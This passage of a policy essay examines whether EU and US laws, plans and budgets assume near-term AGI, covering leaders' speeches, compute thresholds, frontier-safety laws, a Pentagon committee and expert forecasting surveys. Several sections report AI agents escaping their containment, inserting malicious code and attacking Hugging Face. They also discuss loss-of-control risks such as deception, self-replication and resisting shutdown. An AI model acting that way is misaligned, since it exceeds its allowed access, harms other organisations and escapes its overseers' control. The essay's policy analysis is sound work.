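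Klein's interview with Buchanan is a weaker example of policy that relies on AGI. Klein pressed him on what the government had prepared for workers if AGI was really so close, and Buchanan didn't describe much of a plan. An administration that had built its policy around AGI would presumably have had one. The interview suggests that a senior official could expect something like AGI within a few years and still put off planning for its largest consequences.

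Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI in the Trump administration, soon took the opposite view. In August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, which many users found disappointing, he reportedly wrote on social media that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and had now effectively been proven wrong. But a single release can't show where a technology will be in three or five years, and Krishnan's certainty went as far beyond the evidence as von der Leyen's.

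Krishnan's dismissal of near-term AGI makes it harder to argue that American policy depends on it. The White House had published its AI Action Plan only weeks before his remark, and it kept promoting data centres and AI exports afterwards. Krishnan, at least, must have thought these policies had other justifications, such as trade and competition with China. But he was only one adviser, and Masayoshi Son had predicted AGI at the president's side in January. The administration could evidently accommodate both opinions without changing its policies.

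### Companies ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, people inside AI companies began publicly asking for slower AI development. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to the British magazine Prospect.

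In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. He wanted development to slow in both the United States and China, and GZERO Media notes that he admitted slowing it in China would be difficult. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk also expressed support.

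These appeals complicate the charge of commercial interest. In 2025 the scientists had treated Amodei's forecasts as sales talk. A year later he still thought that very powerful AI was close, but he was asking for less of it. A commercial motive less obviously explains a warning about one's own product than praise for it, so his warning should at least be examined.

Sceptics can explain the change without dropping their accusation. GZERO Media points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a product with terrifying powers attracts investors. The companies were also struggling to finance and build enough data centres, which would have been less embarrassing during a general slowdown. In Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She says they listen in awe to anyone from the industry, whether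 enthusiastic or predicting doom, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box".

The financial explanation is plausible for the chief executives, but if asking for speed and asking for delay both count as marketing, no statement by Amodei could count against it. It also fits some of the staff poorly. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he gave up money to make his complaint. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers. He told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

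Giving up money is good evidence that somebody is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right. When an interviewer asked Coxon how AI would end humanity, he mentioned a new virus or attacks on infrastructure, which GZERO Media regards as serious crises that fall well short of extinction. Prospect adds that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* already made such warnings in 2014. Officials should probably treat the insiders as witnesses who have seen models that outsiders haven't but who may be wrong about what those models will lead to, and AI companies should let somebody else check their claims.

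Von der Leyen sided with the industry again in her State of the Union address on 16 September, saying that the heads of the most advanced AI companies had told the EU it was time "to pace the frontier", the phrase from Amodei's title. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she argued that governments had no reason to be vaguer about the danger than the companies were. This time she cited company heads as a reason to slow AI down, whereas in 2025 she had cited them to show how quickly it was coming.

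This time she also cited AI agents that had escaped the environments meant to contain them or inserted malicious code, and the alarm that followed the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators can examine these events, and they matter regardless of when AGI arrives. She gave no date for AGI, and the measures she announced were modest: a meeting with the leading laboratories, and joint work with Canada, the UK and others on testing models, early warning and security. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, noticed another change. In 2025 European AI had been "essential to Europe's future independence", but now she said Europe could draw the greatest value from AI without developing the most advanced models itself. Someone who expected AGI within a year or two, and expected it to decide which countries prosper, would be unlikely to say that.

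### "Super intelligence" and the replies in Congress

Trump refused to slow down. In a post quoted by GZERO Media, he wrote that all AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President", accused people who wanted regulation of helping China, and concluded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is weak evidence of what he expects or when, because it would suit both somebody who believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world and somebody who thought of AI as a very large export industry.

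His vocabulary that autumn is an even less reliable guide. The White House called its September agreement with six technology companies an accord on "Super Intelligence", and it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Express Tribune reported that month that the Chinese statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Common Dreams, "super intelligence" is Trump's term for artificial intelligence. If so, the titles mostly reflect a new name for AI and are not evidence that the American government was preparing for machines far beyond the best human minds.

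Other politicians in Washington use the word in its usual sense. Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill would prohibit the development and use of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency. One document from that month therefore sought to promote superintelligence and another sought to ban it, but the word referred to different things in each.

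In his November post, Alexandr Wang of Meta used "superintelligence" as Sanders does. He announced that it was arriving, described models that would automate AI research and improve themselves, and warned that people could lose control of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and asked the industry to leave its "default path". He offered no test for whether superintelligence had arrived, and nobody knows how to make the measurement that a figure like 1,000 implies.

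Wang's post also looks less like a sacrifice than Coxon's resignation does. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of it but noted that Wang didn't say that Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an agreement with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise, writing that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lay in the people who controlled the technology.

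The members of Congress who replied treated the warning as credible. Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", and asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry. Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to add a national moratorium on data centres to the pause and the ban. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. None of the politicians quoted by Common Dreams cited a forecast or a test result. They relied on the authority of the people giving the warnings, much as von der Leyen had in May 2025. Their sources were somewhat better than hers, because Hinton has no AI company to promote. But relying on an expert's reputation is still much worse than examining the evidence, particularly when other experts disagree.

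European leaders heard from Hinton in person on 13 November 2026, when the heads of the EU's governments met in Dublin for their first strategic discussion of AI. Hinton joined the part about society and safety, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, joined the part about competitiveness, as Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* reports. Before the meeting von der Leyen named loss of control over the technology among the risks to discuss. The leaders set no deadline linked to AGI and agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

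In a video message to the Adopt AI Summit 2026, von der Leyen said that Europe's greatest obstacle would lie in how societies adapt, not in technology. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that she asked for clear rules, human control and new skills for workers. Narayanan and Kapoor had been making a similar argument since April 2025, a month before she told the budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning "already next year".

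## What laws and public programmes assume

Speeches commit governments to little, so stronger evidence that they rely on AGI arriving soon would have to come from laws, plans and budgets. Three questions help in assessing each measure. Does it mention AGI or superintelligence? What triggers its duties or spending? Would it still be justified if everybody knew that AGI would not arrive until after 2050? A measure relies on near-term AGI only if the answer to the last question is no, whatever its wording.

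| Measure | Names AGI or superintelligence? | What triggers its duties or spending | Justified if AGI came after 2050? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | No | Capabilities that match those of the best models, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require high revenue | Yes |
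| EU AI Continent plan (2025) | AGI, in a prediction | Budget decisions | AI factories yes, gigafactories only in part |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | No | Instructions to federal agencies | Yes |
| US-China Commission's proposal (2024) | AGI | A decision by Congress | No |
| Section 1535 of the US defence act for 2026 | AGI, four times | Dates in the statute | Mostly |
| White House Accord (2026) | "Super Intelligence", in the title | A company's decision to sign | Yes |
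| US-China dialogue (2026) | "Super Intelligence", in the American name | Agreement between the two governments | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026 bill) | Superintelligence | A list of capabilities | In part |

The answers in the last column are judgements, and somebody who knew the drafters could reasonably change a few of them.

### Europe's rules for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, much as the British government defines frontier models.

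Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Engineers commonly estimate the figure like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the developer doubles the training text, the figure rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

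The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, but also its reach among business customers, which is unrelated to AGI.

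Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The threshold therefore covered a model that was already on sale when the Act entered into force in August 2024. A member of the European Parliament who thought AGI was impossible could have voted for these rules because thousands of companies build products on a few large models, and a flaw in one model can spread to all the products built on it.

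The fear of losing control of AI is more explicit in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply. Its signatories agree to assess four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources.

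When the Code appeared, the evidence for such behaviour came mostly from laboratory tests in which researchers gave a model an incentive to misbehave, and a sceptic could fairly have called it thin. The provision became much easier to defend a year later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. I don't think it was premature even in 2025, because the Code calls for developers to assess the risk, and laboratory evidence was enough to justify that, though not to justify banning the models. The attack also shows that people can temporarily lose control of a system that isn't AGI, so this part of the Code would still be useful if AGI were decades away.

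### Frontier laws in American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

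SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. None of these requires AGI. For example, a model that knows a lot about viruses and very little about anything else could give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

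SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the published accounts mention no injuries. A model's deception of its developer also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the attack meets those conditions is arguable. If the legislature had written the law mainly to prepare for AGI, it would presumably have required reports of any agents that left their assigned task and attacked another company, even if nobody was hurt.

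New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds safety audits to the usual transparency plans and incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Checking that a company follows its own safety rules is useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or never.

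Crowell & Moring attribute the wave of state laws partly to more powerful models and to recent breaches by AI agents. The breaches can't explain California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, before they happened. The law's history doesn't suggest a panic about AGI either. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had said in 2024 that she didn't know what AGI meant.

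### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The clearest example of reliance on near-term AGI is a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's November 2024 report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority rating.

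The proposal defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different standards. In accounting, a system that matches an ordinary accountant meets the first but not the second, which comes close to superintelligence. If Congress had funded the programme, its managers would not have known which standard to use to decide when the work was complete.

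The original Manhattan Project made sense because American leaders feared that Germany would have an atomic bomb within a few years. If everyone had known in 1942 that an atomic bomb was impossible before 1970, the government might have paid for physics laboratories, but it would hardly have built whole towns in a hurry. Similarly, if AGI were due after 2050, most of the chips the programme bought would be scrap by the time anyone needed them. That timeline might still justify a long research programme, but the commission asked for a race to AGI.

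Whether the proposal was also premature depends on the evidence available in 2024. The recommendation gave no date for AGI, although timing matters most in a race. It is good evidence that an official body was willing to plan around AGI, but not that the government did so. By December 2026, Congress had created a committee but not the programme.

### The Pentagon's AGI committee

The committee originated in a Senate bill, *S. 2604* (Congress Docket), which called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By the time negotiators from both chambers agreed on the annual defence bill in December 2025, it had become the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The defence bill became law on 18 December 2025.

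The committee's name no longer includes AGI, but the committee must still work on it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the copy of the provision in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, mentions AGI four times. The committee must prepare a policy for systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop defences against their use of it.

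Section 1535 doesn't define AGI. It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", and the second term matters only for deciding who may send a representative. The committee will have to choose its own definition of AGI, and existing systems already meet the loosest ones.

The law required the secretary of defense to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report must be public. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027. Congress often puts an expiry date on a committee, and this one has to examine developments "across multiple time horizons", so the date doesn't mean that Congress expected AGI by then.

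The best evidence that Congress assumed near-term AGI is the committee's membership, which consists of 13 senior officials, including the deputy secretary of defense and the second-in-command of each military service. Congress probably wouldn't ask such senior people to meet every quarter about AGI if it expected AGI in 2060. However, much of their work would be needed even without AGI, because they also have to plan how the Pentagon adopts advanced AI of any kind, how commanders can override it, and what it will cost. The committee would therefore be mostly justified even if AGI were expected late, though Congress might then have chosen less senior members.

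Section 1535 is also a small part of the defence act. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of which aim to speed up AI adoption. Another provision requires a common method for assessing the models that the Pentagon already uses. Section 1535 pays for some monitoring in case an early date for AGI proves right, but it does not stake policy on that date, since it buys no weapons or computers on the assumption that AGI is coming.

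### Europe's computing plan

The EU is spending much more on a plan that mentions AGI only as something to move towards. In the AI Continent plan of April 2025, the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane cite this sentence as proof that speculation has entered European policy. The plan's text certainly includes speculation, but whether the budget also depends on it is determined by what the money would buy if the predicted leap did not happen.

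The largest items on the web page for the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* are two kinds of computing centre. One kind, AI factories, gets €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. These are hubs linked to Europe's supercomputers, where researchers and start-ups can train models or adapt existing ones. The budget period began four years before the plan, so the Commission can't have based all of this spending on the plan's prediction. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that there were 19 such hubs by the plan's first anniversary. University work such as analysing medical images can justify spending on them without AGI.

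Gigafactories are harder to justify without the prediction that larger models will keep improving substantially. The European Commission wants up to five of them, each four times as powerful as an AI factory, to train very complex models, and hopes to mobilise €20 billion in public and private money. If larger models stopped bringing large gains, Europe might still want computers that American companies don't own, but it could build smaller ones in more places and use them to run existing models.

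The gigafactory plan is the best European example of a policy that relies on AGI arriving soon, but it does so only in part. A large advance in AI capabilities could justify a gigafactory even if it fell far short of AGI, so the investment depends more on continued progress than on reaching a particular threshold. The Commission has also not yet spent most of the money, and the gigafactories were still in preparation a year after the plan. In September 2026, von der Leyen suggested that Europe could benefit most from AI without building the most advanced models itself. If she meant that, the Commission should probably reconsider how many gigafactories it needs.

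The plan also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Shrishak and Birhane object to the energy this would use, noting that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The objection is serious, but ordinary cloud services also need data centres, so the target doesn't show that anyone is counting on AGI.

### The American plan that left AGI out

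The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) does not mention AGI. It directs federal agencies to remove regulations that slow AI down, speed up permits for data centres, and promote exports of American AI. Its full title begins with "Winning the Race", and the race it describes is for market share and influence. According to its introduction, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, a claim that an administration could also make about ordinary software.

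*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, praised the omission, arguing that AGI has no clear definition and doesn't help a government decide how to develop and deploy AI. It also argued that talk of imminent AGI frightens students, parents and teachers into using AI products, which brings the laboratories more users, data and revenue. In its view, the country lacked a careful, evidence-based strategy for adopting AI.

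This advice is sensible, but it is weak evidence that governments are obsessed with AGI, because CNAS complains that American policy has a "narrow fixation" on the term while praising the government's main AI plan for leaving it out. An advisory commission's earlier Manhattan Project proposal could be cited as an example of the fixation, but the people in charge of policy ignored it.

### "Super Intelligence" as a legal term

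A year later, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already described the use of the new name as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term.

For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that a federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That statute includes systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so the term includes email spam filters when an American agency uses it in a letter. Federal documents written after September 2026 would use the term often,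 but almost never for machines that surpass the best human minds.

The law firm analysis *What’s In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that the order changes no statute, imposes no duties on companies and contains no penalties. Trump has gone further in public. In October he said people who still use the term "artificial intelligence" are "THE ENEMY", and in late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal procedure and could face a free-speech challenge.

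One clause of this branding exercise could later have a large legal effect. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a statutory definition that reflects the abilities of frontier systems, which, according to the order, do "much more than imitate" human intelligence. Only Congress can adopt the definition. If Congress replaced the old definition with the new one, laws that now apply to artificial intelligence could cover more systems or fewer. Even then, the new definition wouldn't assume a date for AGI.

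Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day. Despite its title, its terms are just as ordinary. The companies promise internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls must address cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways, as had happened that summer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

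All these promises would be worth making even if AGI were a century away. The accord's weakness is that they are not binding. It says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". One page of voluntary promises would be an odd response if he truly expected machines far beyond human control within a few years.

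The name of the dialogue with China also doesn't match its content. In September 2026 Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. Existing agents can cause that kind of confusion.

Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force", which brings together officials from several agencies, has 120 days from 4 October, until early 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence". The Pentagon committee's report is due at about the same time and has to discuss artificial general intelligence, even though the administration no longer acknowledges the words "artificial intelligence".

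### Schuett's case for naming capabilities

Most of the binding laws avoid this confusion by not using AGI as a legal category. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett explains why this is good practice. He starts from the requirements for a legal definition. It should cover the cases that need regulation and leave out the rest. People should be able to understand it and tell clearly, without great effort, whether a case falls under it. It should also remain usable as the technology advances.

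He argues that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements. If AI means a system that can achieve goals, the law covers chess programs that threaten nobody. It may also leave out a driverless car that can't recognise pedestrians, because that car fails to achieve its goals, even though it is the kind of car regulators should worry about. He therefore recommends that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and define what causes it, which may be how developers build a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. For example, a rule might apply to facial recognition by the police rather than to AI in general.

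Schuett admits that this is harder to apply to AGI. Nobody knows which technique would produce it, so a law that named one might miss it. A list of uses doesn't work for a machine that can be used for anything. AGI's distinguishing feature is the generality of its intelligence, but he doubts that anyone can define that precisely enough for a court. He suggests that lawmakers instead define capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he describes as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

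This definition fails Schuett's own test, because it would cover a spam filter that repeatedly improves its own performance by learning from its users' corrections. A usable rule would need further conditions, such as the size of the model or how much of the research it does without people. Schuett could accept this, since he recommends combining several elements in a definition. But his AGI example shows that naming a capability isn't enough by itself to make a law precise.

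Compute thresholds have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A developer can work out roughly how many operations a training run will take, so the rule is precise and easy to apply, but the number is only loosely related to danger. Some models above the threshold will be harmless, while some below it may be dangerous, and there may be more of these as developers learn to get better results from less computing. The EU addresses these problems by letting developers contest the presumption and letting the Commission designate smaller models and change the threshold. California relies more heavily on its threshold.

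American bills from 2026 name specific capabilities but keep alarming terms such as "superintelligence". One of them is Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down.

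These criteria are much easier to test than "far exceeds the best human minds", but some of them describe present systems. OpenAI's agents have already got into another company's systems without permission, and AI companies say their models speed up research. The ban might not apply to anything yet if a system had to meet every criterion, but it could apply to models already on sale if one were enough. Prohibiting systems that resist being switched off would make sense however far off AGI is. The pause on all advanced development is much harder to defend if AGI is decades away, so the bill relies partly on AGI arriving soon.

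Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, the capability Schuett named, until federal safeguards are in place. Other proposals are closer to ordinary regulation. The FRONTIER Act, which has bipartisan support, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund to retrain workers, which would be useful in any technological disruption, even if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP expects them to have difficulty enacting such bills, partly because Trump has opposed anything that might slow the industry.

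### Fears that a law doesn't name

A critic can reply that counting words proves very little. Officials who fear AGI know that the term invites ridicule, so they may write "systemic risk" or "catastrophic risk" and mean the same thing. Congress, for example, removed AGI from the Pentagon committee's name but kept it in the committee's duties. Legislators could also leave the term out of a law entirely, and a word count would then miss their concern about AGI.

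The reply is right about wording, so the table has a column for justification. If each law lost everything that only a person worried about AGI would have written, the European Code would lose at most one of its four risks, and California's law one of its three ways for a model to cause a catastrophe. Even these provisions are worth keeping now that real AI agents have gone beyond the limits set for them. The drafters' private fears may explain why the laws exist, but those fears are no longer needed to justify them.

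Fear of AGI could still have affected which risks lawmakers dealt with first. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the largest models had applied since August 2025. Somebody who shares Salvaggio's worry could say that Europe is guarding against speculative dangers while people with documented complaints wait. Another possible explanation is that the technical standards for high-risk uses were late. The dates fit both explanations, and only the drafting papers could show whether expectations about AGI made any difference.

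The binding rules on AI companies therefore don't rely on the assumption that AGI is near. The Manhattan Project proposal, which Congress didn't adopt, does rely on it, and the gigafactories and the bill to ban superintelligence partly do. The AI Now Institute would say that the American government shows its faith in AGI by declining to regulate, which an examination of laws would miss. That is possible, but there is no legal text to check for that belief, and the stated reasons for leaving companies alone are competition with China and economic growth, which Trump could care about without expecting AGI.

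## What experts and forecasters expect

Almost no binding law depends on AGI arriving soon, but some speeches and spending plans do. Whether those were premature depends on what forecasts showed at the time. Critics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society.

### A survey about methods

The survey was part of a larger study. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 24 experienced researchers, led by the society's president, Francesca Rossi, examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They also surveyed the rest of the society, and 475 people responded. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

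In response to one question, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling means building the same kind of system with more data and computing power. The question gave no date and didn't cover when AGI might arrive by some other route.

Salvaggio uses the figure as his main evidence that AGI is unlikely in the near term. For that, he also has to assume that no approach except scaling will produce AGI within the next few years. A doctor can doubt that a higher dose of the present drug will ever cure a disease and still expect a cure within five years, because she knows of a promising new drug. Salvaggio also mentions the limitations of current models, but these are only another reason to think scaling won't be enough.

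Some researchers think that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, yet also that it is at most five years away or already here. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The last three groups make up 66% of respondents, so at least 18% of all respondents, or 19 people, must be in one of those groups and also think a breakthrough is necessary.

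The premise could still be true, since nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. But the AAAI didn't ask about it, so Salvaggio's headline, that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent, needs other support. Surveys that ask for dates provide better evidence, and they were available when he wrote it.

### Asking researchers for a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

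This is much more than matching people across most cognitive work. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that "every task" includes physical ones. A machine that could do all office work but couldn't fix a leaking pipe would therefore not count.

| Survey carried out | Who answered | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% of those invited | 2061 | Not compared here |
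| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions have hardly changed between surveys, so the expected dates are fairly comparable. Those dates barely moved for six years, and a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave a date of 2060. The expected date then became about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

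The latest results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

These dates are not what a typical researcher would write down if someone asked for a year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within ten years. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. If they take the average, the combined forecast for year t is

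F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

where F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI exists by that year, and so on. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 30%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. Adamczewski notes that both the fitting and the combining require judgement, so another analyst could get a somewhat different date from the same answers.

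A single forecast year also doesn't show how the probability is spread over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey that put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The researchers surveyed therefore considered HLMI unlikely in the near term but far from impossible.

The last column of the table is harder to explain. Respondents expected the automation of every occupation to become possible 56 years after HLMI. It should become possible no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do the tasks of every occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves. But as a group, researchers evidently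 give very different dates when a question mentions occupations instead of tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, suggests that full automation comes later because companies must also deploy the technology. Deployment can't be the whole explanation, since the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*. The RAND review also once describes HLMI as doing "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That much easier standard comes from an older survey and makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the 2024 survey don't know why the gap is so large.

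### Panels, forecasting sites and the AI Futures Project

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI again means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under the full definition, the system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, be on sale, and cost no more to run than five times what a person costs.

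The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

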